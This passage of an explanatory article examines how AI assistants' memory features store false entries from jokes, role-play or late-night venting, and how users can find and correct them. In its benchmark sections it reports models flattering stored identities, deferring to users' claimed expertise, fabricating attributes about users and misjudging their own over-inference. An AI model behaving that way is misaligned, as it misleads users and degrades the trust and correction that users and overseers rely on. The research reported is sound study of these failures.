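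new score = (W × old score + S × new observation) / (W + S)

W is the weight of the earlier evidence and S is the weight of the new message. After each message, W grows by S. Suppose Colm's attitude to his job stands at 0.8 out of 1 and W is 20. One furious message with a score of 0 and a weight of 1 lowers it only to 0.76. If W were 1, the same message would lower it to 0.4. The rule still depends on a sensible value for S, and ten messages from one night should together count as roughly one observation.

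### Keeping the episode without the trait

The safest way to store the 1 a.m. message is as a record of what Colm said: "Said in March, after an outage, that he was done with engineering." That record is almost certainly accurate, even though the message is weak evidence that he wants a new career. If he complains again in May, the record becomes part of the evidence for a pattern.

Dated records of past conversations can be very useful. Nie and colleagues removed each of PersonaVLM's four kinds of memory in turn. Removing the dated records lowered its score on their benchmark by 12 percentage points with shorter histories and 5 with longer ones. Removing any of the other three lowered it by less than 2 points.

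An assistant may fail to draw the right conclusion from a record of what someone said. Feng and colleagues examined 722 cases in which Mem0 recalled a fact but the answer did not use it. In 53% of them, giving the model the original conversation did not help, but stating the fact plainly did. This share was 70% for facts mentioned only in passing. An allergy therefore needs its own short entry, not just a mention in a summary of a lunch booking. A mood can stay in the summary, where it will have less influence on unrelated answers.

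A system can also store a conclusion as tentative. *Belief Memory* (2026) stores several candidate conclusions with a probability for each, and preserves the uncertainty when it retrieves them. Colm's message might produce the candidate "wants to leave engineering, 14%". *Not Yet in the Profile* (2026) instead puts unresolved interpretations in a buffer that the answering model never reads. It also learns rules for each user about when to accept an interpretation, wait or revise it.

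The buffer seems better for a political view or a career crisis. A model given the entry "wants to leave engineering, 14%" might still mention a new career, and the low probability would do little to reassure Colm if he saw the entry. The visible version is better for the allergy because even a small chance of one should affect what the assistant recommends.

### Decay and expiry

Some memory systems give each entry a weight that falls over time. *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (2026) uses

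w = e^(−λt)

where t is the number of conversation turns since the fact last came up. It removes an entry when its weight drops below 0.1. With λ at 0.69 for a passing state, the weight halves every turn and the entry disappears after four. At 0.05, for matters of current interest, an entry that the system never uses lasts 46 turns. Core facts about who the user is have a λ of 0 and never fade.

How the system categorizes a claim therefore matters far more than how much time passes. If it files "is a physicist" as a core fact, that entry will stay indefinitely. Decay suits facts that have stopped being true, but Colm's claim was never true.

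Counting turns is also the wrong way to judge whether a mood has passed, because moods fade even when no one is typing. *DMF* (2026) defends the method on the grounds that a user who pauses for an hour should not lose memories. That makes sense for keeping track of a conversation. But if Colm logs off angry and returns three weeks later, no turns have passed, and a system that counts them would treat his anger as fresh.

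*Fortunate Recall* (2026) bases the rate at which a stored fact loses weight on how that kind of fact changes, so it treats a chronic illness differently from a lunch order. A fact about tomorrow's flight expires after the flight, much as ChatGPT now revises the dates of a trip. Hobbies have a half-life of 8 days before the system adjusts for how often it uses them. At that rate, a hobby would have 7% of its original weight after a month, but few people give up a hobby that quickly. The weight therefore reflects how recently the subject came up more than whether the fact is still true.

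No single rate will suit everyone. *Some Memories Must Fade* (2026) lists as a requirement that a system learn from each user's history how long information persists, because the same type of information can be lasting for one person and brief for another. Colm's despair after an outage is usually over by morning, while someone else's might last for months.

Several systems also slow or reverse decay when they retrieve an entry. In *LSREP* (2026), unused conversation turns lose about 5% of their weight a day, and each retrieval restores 0.15. This keeps useful material available, but a retrieval provides no new evidence about Colm (its likelihood ratio is 1), so it should never make the system more certain of an entry. The same system lets turns tagged "creative" fade by only about 1% a day and never below 0.3, so that long stories survive. The smuggler scene would outlast most of Colm's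 serious messages, which is harmless only while it keeps its tag.

### Strict or permissive storage?

The strictest form of automatic memory would store only what users ask it to. This would keep out all four of Colm's misleading entries, and users would rarely be surprised by what the assistant remembered. A request shows that the user expects the assistant to keep the information, but it does not prove that the information is true, since someone testing the assistant can also type "remember that I'm a physicist".

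Another reason to be strict is that even accurate entries can have too much influence. In an example from Tan and colleagues, a user had praised the jazz guitarist Pat Metheny. The researchers later asked for a musician to represent a country at a diplomatic event. With four of the five memory systems they tested, GPT-5.6 Luna named Metheny in all ten of its answers, and some of those answers had him representing France, although he is American. Without memory, it suggested four different musicians. If a true preference can distort answers this much, storing a false one is probably more harmful than it seems.

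The best argument for permissive storage is that people often reveal important facts while asking for something else. Feng and colleagues describe a user who mentions a peanut allergy in an email that the assistant is polishing. To measure how often systems miss such facts, they wrote three versions of conversations about 1,000 preferences and personal facts. The user stated the fact outright in one version, mentioned it as a side detail in another, and in the third never stated it but kept talking about related things.

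| System | Recall when stated outright | Recall as a side detail | Recall when only implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 97.7% | 30.9% | 52.3% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet with the full history | 99.3% | 49.0% | 80.4% |

Side details were harder to recall than facts the user never stated, probably because the conversation was about something else. These models are now old, but Claude missed half of the side details even with every conversation in front of it. Keeping all the text is therefore not enough, and an assistant also has to pick out details such as an allergy mentioned in an email.

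If an assistant waits until a fact is needed before saving it, the fact may already be gone. *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?* (2026) studied assistants that run on a user's own device and compress past conversations to save space. A user might mention on Monday that penicillin causes a rash and ask a question on Friday that depends on it, but the software must select what to discard before the question is asked. When the software could keep only 20% of the conversation memory, none of the methods preserved any blocks containing such facts.

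These experiments measure failures to store information. The facts in them are true, so they don't penalize a system for accepting everything it is told. The case for storing more information also depends on correcting stored memories well, and the hand-checked links in PGMem suggest that small models are bad at detecting contradictions.

Storing facts only on request effectively sets a very high threshold of confidence for all of them, while storing widely sets a very low one. The right threshold might be 2% for an allergy and 95% for a political view, so either policy is badly wrong for one of them. A better design would search ordinary messages for safety facts and store them on slight evidence, but leave political labels for the user to add. For most other things, it could keep a dated record and wait for more evidence before drawing a conclusion, provided the user has agreed to that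 much record-keeping.

### Colm's five messages

With some plausible numbers, the calculation gives a different result for each of Colm's messages. The chances in this table allow for what the assistant already knows about him:

| Literal claim | Chance that it is true | Chance needed to store it | What to store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to leave engineering | 14% | 75% | "Said in March, after an outage, that he was done with engineering" |
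| Is divorced | 1% | 83% | At most "enjoys acting out crime stories" |
| Is a physicist | 5% | 75% | Nothing, but skip the basics in this conversation |
| Opposes universal suffrage | 17% | 95% | Nothing |
| Is allergic to peanuts | 67% | 2% | "Is allergic to peanuts", with the date and the restaurant request |

The allergy starts at 2%, like the unknown user's physics, but ends much higher. People booking a team lunch rarely invent an allergy, so s is 0.95 and q is only 0.001. The voting remark uses the earlier example with s at 0.5. Even if the system were certain that Colm meant it, the chance would rise only to 67%, still well below the level required for a political label.

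The other decisions don't depend on the exact numbers either. If the assistant knew nothing about Colm's job, "is a physicist" would reach 49%, which might justify a question but not an entry. The divorce starts at 0.5% because the assistant knows that Colm is married. Even if the assistant had missed the start of the smuggler scene and set s to 0.5, the chance of a divorce would rise only to about 5%.

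The allergy would be worth noting even if Colm had mentioned it during the smuggler's dinner. With s at 0.1 and the original value of q, the chance that it is real would be 4%, which is twice the threshold. The assistant should store "may be allergic to peanuts, mentioned during a role-play" and ask him about it when the scene is over.

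## How a wrong entry persists and spreads

Suppose the assistant wrongly stored "is divorced" after Colm's smuggler scene. The entry can lead to more false entries, affect answers about other subjects, and prompt replies from Colm that make it look true.

### New guesses from old entries

A model that knows a little about someone tends to fill in the rest. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) measured this with a benchmark called MirageBench, which contains 150 invented people, each with a profile of 15 attributes. Twelve models received only three facts about each person, such as that someone is a software engineer, went rock climbing last weekend and has a cat that knocked over a coffee. The models then did six tasks for that person, such as choosing a birthday gift, writing a letter of recommendation and describing the person's home.

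Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, found 143,616 claims about the users in the answers and sorted them into four groups. *Grounded* claims repeat what the user said, and *reasonable* claims go one common-sense step further. *Stereotyped* claims rely on what people of a certain kind are usually like, and *fabricated* claims have no basis at all. The last two groups count as over-inference:

over-inference rate = (stereotyped + fabricated claims) ÷ all claims

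Every model had a rate between 35% and 49%, and the average was 42%. A human annotator who labelled 400 of the claims agreed with the judge 95% of the time on whether a claim was over-inference.

The tasks explain part of this. Asking an assistant to describe a home it knows nothing about invites a guess, and the rate for that task was 58%, compared with 27% for the birthday gift. When the researchers asked the same models to list what they could infer about the user, the judge rated fewer than 5% of the claims incorrect. An invented detail in a description does little lasting harm unless the memory system saves it as a fact.

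MirageBench used only true facts, so it does not show what happens after an assistant saves a false one. A false entry would probably make things worse, because even careful inferences from it can be wrong. If memory wrongly records that Colm is divorced, the assistant could sensibly infer that he lives alone, and the judge might well rate that inference as reasonable, even though he lives with his wife.

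### Can a model check its own guesses?

Sun and colleagues also asked each model to classify the claims in its own answers. Here are five of the twelve models:

| Model | Over-inference according to the judge | Over-inference according to the model itself |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 49% | 13% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 20% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 43% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35% | 43% |

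Models whose self-reports showed less over-inference tended to over-infer more (rank correlation −0.60). The estimate is rough because it covers only twelve models (95% confidence interval −0.90 to +0.06). Still, a developer who chose the model with the best self-report would have picked the worst one, Qwen3 8B. This mismatch probably arises because some models apply the word "reasonable" much more loosely than others.

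Self-checks are more useful for comparing answers from the same model. Models that audited their own answers ranked a better one above a worse one 58% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A memory system could therefore have a model flag its own most doubtful entries, but the threshold would need to be set for that model.

### Eight rounds of memory

A small pilot tested memory by giving each of twelve models a new message from the user in each of eight rounds and having it update a structured profile. GPT-5.5's profile grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes after the first round to 125 after the eighth, and nine of the models added attributes at a nearly constant rate. The five models whose profiles grew fastest removed only 0.4% to 5% of their attributes per round. At those rates, an attribute from the first round has a 70% to 97% chance of surviving to the eighth.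 Two small models removed 70% to 82% per round, which would remove errors but also most of the good inferences.

The growth alone proves little, because the pilot followed only two personas and told the models not to remove earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them. Sun and colleagues also found no case in which a model retracted an inference because of a later contradiction. This is more interesting, because the instructions allowed such corrections. In their example, GPT-5.5 kept "urban professional lifestyle" after the user described visiting a big city "for the first time for fun". But someone can work in a city without having visited a really big one, so a model could keep that entry and still follow its instructions.

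### How long an error lasts

Other researchers have studied false entries directly by planting known errors in memory and tracking them. *MemDoctor* (2026) reports that 80% of the distorted values were still in memory at the end of the dialogue. The distortions raised the share of wrong answers by 43 percentage points, and 97% of those wrong answers quoted the distorted record.

Distortions raised the failure rate by 68 points when nothing else the system had kept supported the right answer, but by only 10 points when other records or saved images did. By that measure, "is divorced" is one of Colm's less dangerous false entries, because he mentions his wife in other conversations. "Opposes universal suffrage" is more dangerous because he hardly ever discusses voting, so the assistant has nothing to compare it with.

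*When Errors Become Memories* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared how long an error stays visible in an assistant's replies with how long it stays stored in memory. The researchers tested two small models, Qwen2.5 7B and OLMo 3 7B. They planted one error in the assistant's reply at the third turn of each conversation, kept the cases in which the error entered memory, and followed it for twelve more turns. One turn after the error, the share of Qwen's ordinary replies containing it was 58 percentage points higher than in a matching conversation without it. After twelve turns, the difference was 4 points. For OLMo, the difference fell from 64 points to 7.

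The error lasted longer in the assistant's memory and in its answers to direct questions about the planted fact than in its other replies, so a user could see several normal replies and wrongly conclude that the assistant had dropped it. If Colm asks only about databases for a month, he won't find out what the assistant has stored about his marriage.

Whether the error persisted also depended on the memory's design. It gradually faded when the system rewrote one running summary after every turn, but remained when the system stored each exchange separately and searched for relevant ones. Separate records make it easier to trace an error to its source, but they also preserve the error until something removes it.

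### When an entry affects unrelated answers

Three benchmarks test how models use memory when they answer questions. They mostly use entries that are true of an invented user, so they measure how models misuse memories, not whether they save false ones. The results still matter for false entries, because a false entry looks the same to the model as a true one.

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,700 test items about 20 users with long conversation histories. The items test whether an assistant brings up irrelevant personal details, agrees too readily, or gives nearly the same answer to different questions. In one item, a user who often talks about cooking asks about the difference between HTTP and HTTPS, two protocols for loading web pages, and a good answer doesn't mention cooking.

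Adding memory lowered the models' scores by 26% to 61%. This comparison somewhat favours models without memory, since they can't bring up personal details such as a user's cooking. Comparing memory systems is more informative. GPT-4o mini scored 83 out of 100 without memory and 56 with a simple search of past material, but only about 40 to 42 with MemU and MEMOS, two more elaborate systems that organise stored information into a fuller profile of the user. These two systems did better than simple search on a separate test of recall, so making a profile easier to use seems to have a drawback.

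Hu and colleagues also looked at *attention*, the weights that determine how strongly a model draws on each piece of text in its input. Per word, the models gave stored memories more than twice as much attention as the user's question. The memory systems also fetched entries when nothing relevant existed. An irrelevant entry can therefore reach the model often and carry considerable weight, although attention is only a rough guide to what shapes an answer.

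### The cat's party

*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models leave out a stored preference when it doesn't suit the request. Its benchmark, RPEval, pairs a preference with an everyday request, and the model must decide whether the preference should determine the answer, support it or play no part. For instance, if someone who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for something to fall asleep to, the assistant should ignore that preference.

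People correctly ignored irrelevant preferences 86% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 did so 38% of the time, GPT-4.1 28%, GPT-5 12% and Qwen2.5 7B 6%, although the instructions told the models to judge whether each memory applied. The researchers concluded that more capable models are worse at this. Their figures support that conclusion only weakly, because the smallest of the four models did worst.

One proposed explanation for the failures is *attraction bias*, a tendency to repeat and amplify words that are already in the context. In one example, a user asks for a gift for a cat, and the stored preference contains unrelated words such as "reunion" and "lively". Those words become more likely to appear in the answer and push it towards a party theme. Google describes a similar problem in Gemini, which it calls "tunnel vision".

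Attraction bias would let a false entry influence the model's answers even if the model never mentioned it. An assistant with "is divorced" in its memory might suggest quieter restaurants or smaller flats without mentioning a divorce, so Colm would have no reason to ask why.

Feng, Gan and colleagues built a method that reduces this behaviour. It estimates how the user would have phrased the request if they had wanted the preference to count, then compares that with what they typed. For example, someone who wanted a party for the cat would probably have mentioned a party. The method fixed about 80% of a set of bad answers collected from a large commercial assistant.

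### Leakage and agreement

PersistBench tests two kinds of memory misuse. In *cross-domain leakage*, an entry about one part of life affects an answer about another where it doesn't belong. In *memory-induced sycophancy*, the assistant agrees with a stored belief or flatters a stored identity when the question calls for a neutral answer. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote 200 samples of each kind and added 100 in which using memory was appropriate. Each sample has a question and 4 to 16 entries. A model fails a leakage or sycophancy sample if any of three answers misuses memory.

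The median failure rate across 18 models was 53% for leakage and 97% for sycophancy. Four of the models show how differently they behaved:

| Model | Leakage | Sycophancy | Failure to use helpful memories properly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 88% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 100% | 4% |

The researchers used a search procedure to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, then kept those that also made other models fail, so these figures don't estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use. Newer models have since replaced all four. But the memories clearly contributed to the failures. When the researchers swapped memories at random between samples, leakage fell to between a half and a twelfth of its former level, and switching memory off substantially reduced sycophancy.

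Leakage was worst when memories about education affected answers about health, with a failure rate of 61%. Colm's false physics career could affect the answers to his medical questions in the same way. For example, the assistant might skip a basic warning because it assumed he already knew it.

Sycophancy is a greater risk with that entry. One group of PersistBench samples tests whether a model defers to a user with claimed expertise, and the average failure rate was 92%. If Colm makes a mistake about entropy, an assistant that has him recorded as a physicist may be less likely to correct him. He may still be getting worse explanations months later without knowing it.

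One test in OP-Bench comes closer to false entries. Its questions mention plausible but untrue things about the user's past, which the assistant should not confirm. GPT-4o mini scored 68 out of 100 without memory and 22 to 27 with it. So an assistant with a record of the user may be more willing to accept new false claims about that user, perhaps because they sound like things it should remember.

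### Simon Willison's pelicans

The software developer Simon Willison published part of his ChatGPT profile in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier* (2025). He had asked ChatGPT to dress his dog in a pelican costume in a picture, and it also added a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay". ChatGPT explained that it did this partly because he had mentioned being there. Willison then used a prompt that made ChatGPT print its summary of him.

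ChatGPT's summary of Willison called him "an avid birdwatcher with a particular fondness for pelicans". It cited conversations about pelican migration and local wildlife as evidence, but also jokes and fictional scenarios about pelicans. Willison said he has other interests too, but didn't say the description was wrong. The jokes and stories may have made an existing interest look larger, but his account doesn't show that ChatGPT invented one from his experiments.

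ChatGPT handled Willison's role-play well. It recorded that he sometimes asks for entertaining personas, such as a Russian-accented walrus, and still expects practical content. This entry describes how he uses the assistant, as "enjoys acting out crime stories" does for Colm. Willison had worried that an occasional silly conversation would have too much influence, but admitted that the model showed "quite good taste" in summarising him.

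The clearest damage was to Willison's test of how well a model could guess where a photo was taken. He realised afterwards that ChatGPT's memory already included his location, Half Moon Bay, from earlier chats. Although the stored location was correct, it made the result meaningless, and he had to run the whole experiment again.

His main complaint was that he carefully chooses what text a model receives, and ChatGPT was now adding a profile he had not approved. This is only one case, from an early version of the feature, and he knows much more about these systems than most users. Someone who had never thought to print the profile might have just found the sign odd.

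### Can a reply make an error look true?

A wrong entry could also strengthen itself through the user's replies. Suppose the assistant has stored that Colm is divorced, and he asks for a curry recipe:

1. The assistant gives quantities for one person and does not say why.
2. Colm doubles them and asks how long to cook the rice.
3. The memory system records that he cooks for one.
4. The next time he asks about holidays, the assistant has two entries suggesting that he lives alone.

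Colm has confirmed nothing, but the record now looks as if he had. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that persistent memory can strengthen this kind of loop, because users see the conversation but may not see the stored profile behind it. The argument is conceptual and includes no measurements.

Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, measured a loop using simulated users. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 the profiles of 300 people from US census data and had it play each person through 80 sessions with an assistant. Four models served as the assistant, with and without access to memory. After each session, the assistant's model added a summary to the record. The researchers then checked how many of 24 attributes, such as age, income and marital status, a model could infer from that record.

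When the assistant had memory, 38% of its replies used information about the user that came only from earlier sessions. Users did not comment on 66% of the assistant's references to their attributes, confirmed 28% and corrected 5%. The low correction rate is not alarming in itself, because most of the references were correct. But the summaries sometimes included things that only the assistant had suggested, although the instructions were to record only what the user said.

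To test whether the loop strengthened itself, the researchers removed all references to some randomly chosen attributes from the assistant's replies for ten sessions. Users then revealed those attributes less often, as expected, but the drop was 2.3 times as large as the effect of single replies would predict. Each reference therefore seems to prompt an immediate response and also make later references more likely.

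This result mostly concerns true information. Kaneko and colleagues report that simulated users corrected a substantial share of wrong values when they could speak freely, but the assistant often recorded uncorrected values again and used them in its next guess. Simulated users who were trying to hide personal facts rarely corrected mistakes, because a correction would have revealed the truth.

Eight real people also took part in a pilot. With memory on, they left 80% of the assistant's references to their attributes uncorrected and corrected 5%. But they were told not to state those attributes, which would discourage corrections, and the researchers did not record which references were wrong. The simulations therefore support the loop, and people's replies look similar, but the pilot did not test whether a wrong entry becomes more firmly established with real users. Neither part of the study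 began with a joke or a role-play.

Experiments by Xiao and colleagues suggest that an error persists more through the assistant's memory than through the user's replies. Three turns after planting an error, they restored the memory, the conversation or both to the correct state. Restoring only the memory removed 70% of the remaining effect, restoring only the conversation removed 28%, and restoring both removed 98%. They found little sign that the two routes amplified each other.

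Xiao and colleagues saw errors fade, whereas Kaneko and colleagues saw a self-reinforcing loop. The difference may come from how the memory systems worked and how long they ran. In their main experiments, Xiao and colleagues rewrote the memory at every turn for twelve turns. Kaneko and colleagues added summaries for 80 sessions and never rewrote them. An error might therefore fade from a summary that the system keeps rewriting but build up in a record that only grows.

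Kaneko and colleagues weakened the loop by telling the assistant not to state or assume the user's attributes, or ask the user to confirm them, unless the user raised them. The share of attributes that a model could infer fell to about the level without memory, and the answers stayed nearly as good. But if the assistant never mentions the divorce, Colm is less likely to discover the false entry, even though it does less damage.

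### Do newer systems correct themselves?

Newer systems, including those of ChatGPT and Claude, revise what they store, which is the best reply to these worries. The fading that Xiao and colleagues observed also suggests that frequent rewriting helps.

Revision helps most when later conversations contain evidence against the entry. If Colm asks for ideas for an anniversary present for his wife, comparing that request with the entry about his divorce gives good reason to delete the entry, though it could also lead the system to wrongly record that he has remarried. But he may never say anything that contradicts a false entry about his political views.

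Revision can also make a false entry sound more settled without correcting it. For example, a system might change "is going through a divorce" to "got divorced in 2026" because time has passed.

Kaneko and colleagues repeated their experiment with Mem0, which adds, rewrites and deletes individual facts. With both assistants they tried, memory still added 10 percentage points to the share of attributes that a model could infer, close to the 8 and 11 points with summaries that were never rewritten. Rewriting therefore does not stop the loop, but the experiment counted only correct inferences, so it did not measure how well Mem0 removes false ones.

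No published result settles how well current products remove wrong entries. OpenAI's test of whether memory stays current uses facts that were once true, and the errors that Xiao and colleagues planted came from assistant replies in small models. A convincing test would have to store something a user said in a role-play or as a joke and then check whether ordinary conversation removed it.

### From a bad suggestion to a lasting label

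Most wrong entries will do little harm. An itinerary with too many coffee shops or an unwanted sign in a picture wastes a moment of the user's time, and the mistake is easy to see. Mistakes are harder to notice when they cause the assistant to leave something out. If its memory wrongly records that Colm is leaving engineering, it may stop suggesting courses or promotions in his field, and he may not realize that anything is missing.

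A label about health, politics or character can do more damage because it changes how the assistant interprets other things the user says. *MemGuard* (2026) includes an error category for memories that go far beyond what a user said, and gives "User has anxiety disorder" as an illustration rather than a measured case. If such an entry came from one bad week, the assistant might later treat a racing heart as anxiety when it should suggest seeing a doctor. An assistant with "opposes universal suffrage" in Colm's profile could slant its answers towards a view he expressed only to provoke it. PersistBench found a similar effect with stored beliefs.

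Such labels can also reach other people. Someone might see the profile on a shared screen, or the assistant might pass details to another service during a task. A reader who finds "unstable at work" in a profile will probably take it more seriously than they would the late-night message behind it, because it looks like a judgement based on many conversations. A false entry may feel as intrusive to the user as an embarrassing true one, but it can also lead others to treat them as someone they are not.

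Avoiding the subject may not protect the user. In experiments by Kaneko and colleagues, simulated users trying to keep their attributes private sometimes declined to discuss them. The model's next guesses leaned towards more sensitive possibilities, such as having a disability or no health insurance. This made the guesses more accurate for users who had those attributes and less accurate for everyone else. If a person refuses to talk about a wrong health label, the model could therefore give them another one.

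## How users can prevent, find and correct a wrong entry

Colm can say in seconds whether he was playing a smuggler, which a memory system can only estimate. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all let users keep a conversation out of memory, and see and change what the assistant has stored. These controls work best for users who know beforehand that a message will be misleading, or who already suspect that a particular entry is wrong.

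### Before the conversation

A user who plans to act out a scene can choose among several settings:

| Setting | When the user can choose it | Can the chat affect later ones? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT temporary chat | Before it starts | Only if the user saves it |
| Claude incognito chat | Before it starts | No |
| Claude chat with memory off | Before the first message | Yes, if Claude finds it in a search |
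| Gemini temporary chat | Before it starts | No |
| Gemini chat with Personal Intelligence off | At any time | Yes |

Turning off Claude's memory for a single chat stops Claude from storing "is divorced" during the smuggler scene. But Anthropic keeps the chat in Colm's history, where Claude can find it when searching past chats. Gemini's switch is even less useful here. Google explains that turning off Personal Intelligence stops a chat from using what Gemini knows about the user, but later chats can still draw on that chat. Colm's story could therefore still affect what Gemini later treats as true of him.

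He might instead turn memory off for his whole account, play the scene and turn memory on again the next morning. This works in Claude, which doesn't later add conversations held while memory was paused. It may not work in ChatGPT. OpenAI warns that once Memory is back on, ChatGPT may create memories from any chats still in the user's history.

A separate project suits a story that goes on for weeks. With project-only memory, ChatGPT can't refer to the story in chats outside the project, or to those chats when continuing the story. Claude users can get a similar separation by turning off account memory for the project.

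Most of these settings come too late for messages the user didn't plan to send. By the time Colm was venting at 1 a.m., Claude would no longer have let him switch memory off for that chat. ChatGPT's locked chats come closest to a control that works mid-conversation, because new messages in a locked chat don't affect regular chats. But ChatGPT keeps whatever it remembered before the user locked the chat, and if the user permanently unlocks it, ChatGPT may use the whole conversation.

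Keeping a message out of memory doesn't make it private. On Claude's business plans, the account's owners can export incognito chats. If Colm complains about his job in an incognito chat on his employer's account, his employer could read it.

### During the conversation

A notice when an entry is saved would let Colm object while he still remembers what he meant. OpenAI says ChatGPT notifies users when it saves or updates a saved memory. Such notices work better for the older list of memories than for the newer profile, which may change while the user is away.

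Claude shows a notice each time it saves something on a sensitive topic, if the user has allowed such topics. If someone's mobile app is too old to display the notice, Claude doesn't save the information. This rule is sensible and could cover more subjects. It would alert Colm to an entry about his politics or his allergy, but Anthropic promises no such notice for ordinary entries about work or relationships.

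Colm can also make a correction in the chat, which all three assistants accept. "That was a joke" is a poor correction because it doesn't identify the claim or say what is true. After the remark about voting, it would be unclear whether he was joking about history exams, taking away votes or both. "I'm married, and the divorce was only part of the story" is much clearer.

### Finding a wrong entry

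Claude's record is the easiest to check. According to Anthropic, everything Claude remembers is listed by topic, and the user can open, edit or delete each topic. But if an employer turns memory off for the whole organisation, Claude keeps the entries and employees can no longer see or delete them. Claude can use those entries again if the employer turns memory back on.

ChatGPT's memory summary is less complete. OpenAI says that the summary may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources that it doesn't show individually. If the summary doesn't mention a divorce, Colm therefore can't conclude that ChatGPT has no record of one. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a reply describes saved memories as "user-controlled and editable" and the summary as an automatically generated overview. Editing a saved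 memory corrects the stored sentence itself, while the summary only describes material that ChatGPT holds elsewhere.

The sources that ChatGPT sometimes lists under an answer can be more revealing. If ChatGPT gives Colm a single-serving curry recipe and lists the smuggler chat as a source, he can open that chat, mark it as not relevant or delete it. But the list may not show everything that shaped the answer. Gemini has a similar label for saved information, but Google says the label sometimes appears by mistake.

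Gemini's memory summary includes facts from connected apps as well as chats. In *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, Ellis (2026) considers reading the summary better than asking Gemini what it remembers, which gives inconsistent and sometimes incomplete answers. The summary is always in English, even for facts from chats in other languages, such as Ellis's mention of her two cats in an Afrikaans conversation. Unlike a plain fact, a joke might lose its tone in translation and be hard for the person who made it to recognise.

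Asking the assistant about a specific subject is still worthwhile, because the errors that Xiao and colleagues planted lasted longer in answers to direct questions than in ordinary replies. But users would only think to ask "What do you know about my marriage?" if they already suspected an error.

### Deleting a chat or an entry

Once Colm has found the entry, he might expect that deleting it, or the chat it came from, would be enough. Often it isn't:

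| What the user does | What may remain |
|---|---|
| Deletes a ChatGPT chat | A saved memory that came from it |
| Deletes a ChatGPT saved memory | The chat that mentions the same thing |
| Chooses "Don't mention this again" in ChatGPT | The information and its source |
| Deletes a Claude chat | All memory entries that came from it |
| Disconnects an app from Gemini | Anything from the app that appears in past chats |

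Under OpenAI's current rule, a user who wants to remove a saved memory completely must delete both the memory and the chat in which they first shared the information. They should also remove the information from the summary, other chats (including archived ones), stored files and connected apps. The changes can take time to spread, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

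For Colm, following this advice would mean deleting a story he enjoyed so that ChatGPT stops treating him as divorced. He could correct the summary and keep the chat, but OpenAI doesn't explain what happens if the background process reads the scene again. The instructions are also confusing, because OpenAI tells users to delete an item from the memory summary, but the only delete command it describes there removes everything in the summary and turns memory off.

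"Don't mention this again" is a poor choice for a false entry because OpenAI promises only that ChatGPT will refer to the information less. If the entry still influences answers, Colm has only made that influence harder to notice.

Users usually edit a memory by giving the assistant another instruction. Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory* explains that the user describes the change in a text box and Claude makes it. Gemini offers both direct editing and a text box. Ellis used the box to type "Remove the fact that I have two cats", and Gemini could no longer say how many cats she had. But it still remembered that she had changed something about cats, perhaps because of the history of changes that Keverenge describes. This is harmless with cats, but if Colm removed a false health label, a leftover note that he had changed something about his health could lead the assistant to make new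 guesses.

Facts from connected apps are harder to remove. In March 2026, before launching the summary, Google told users to delete every chat containing the information and also disconnect the app. If Gemini took someone for a heavy metal fan because of a brother's concert tickets, that person would have to disconnect Gmail and lose everything else Gemini does with it. Deleting the ticket receipt from Gmail might take days to have any effect.

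A user who no longer trusts the record can start again. Claude's reset permanently deletes every memory, including those in projects. ChatGPT can delete the contents of the summary, and Gemini users can disable Memory, delete their chats and stop Google from keeping new ones. Starting again would also delete the record of Colm's allergy, the entry he most needs the assistant to have.

### Corrections that do not last

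An assistant can also accept a correction and later act as if it had never received it. Venkatachary lists "overlooking corrections" among the known problems with Google's Personal Intelligence and says it often happens with ambiguous prompts. In the example, a user says "I don't usually eat steak", and a week later Gemini suggests a steakhouse. Because "usually" leaves room for exceptions, Gemini may have kept the correction but given it too little weight. Google gives no figures, and it published the list ten months before users could edit a memory summary.

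Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, studied people correcting an assistant over two weeks. They built a companion that estimates how a user feels about an event, talks it through with them and carries notes into later sessions. Nineteen adults completed 1,093 sessions with it. After each session they rated from 1 to 7 how well it had understood them, and a rating of 4 or lower prompted them to write a correction.

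In interviews afterwards, six participants described feedback that the companion had acted on. Nine described corrections that didn't last, or said they had eventually stopped correcting it. One woman complained that the companion exaggerated her feelings, and it then used calmer language. Another participant gave a clarification that the companion didn't carry forward.

The companion's design probably explains some of these failures. Its memory held at most 150 words and only the two most recent corrections, so a third correction would replace the oldest even if the oldest mattered more. The companion updated this memory only after the evening session, although participants averaged about four sessions a day. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can store far more, so the study doesn't show how often they lose corrections.

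The study is more informative about what users do when an assistant misreads them. Some gave up correcting it, and others changed how they wrote. The woman whose feelings the companion had taken as "way too extreme" began to soften her wording, and another participant learned to state emotions explicitly. Such changes may improve the next answer, but they also affect what a memory system records, since a user who plays down every bad day to avoid an overreaction will look calmer than they are.

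Corrections also tend to come at bad moments. Among the 12 participants who had both sessions with corrections and sessions without them, mood fell on average by 0.27 points on a nine-point scale in the sessions with corrections and rose by 0.56 points in the others. Being misunderstood probably led to both the correction and the worse mood, so correcting the companion may not itself have done any harm. But someone in Colm's state at 1 a.m. is unlikely to want to edit a profile as well.

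### Which inferences do people accept?

Users object to only some of the conclusions that software draws about them. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, tested this with 18 regular ChatGPT users and their own chat histories. A program extracted facts from each person's messages, drew inferences from those facts, and linked every inference to the messages behind it. Participants judged 215 inferences. They picked about half themselves, and the program chose the rest, which it had rated as sensitive.

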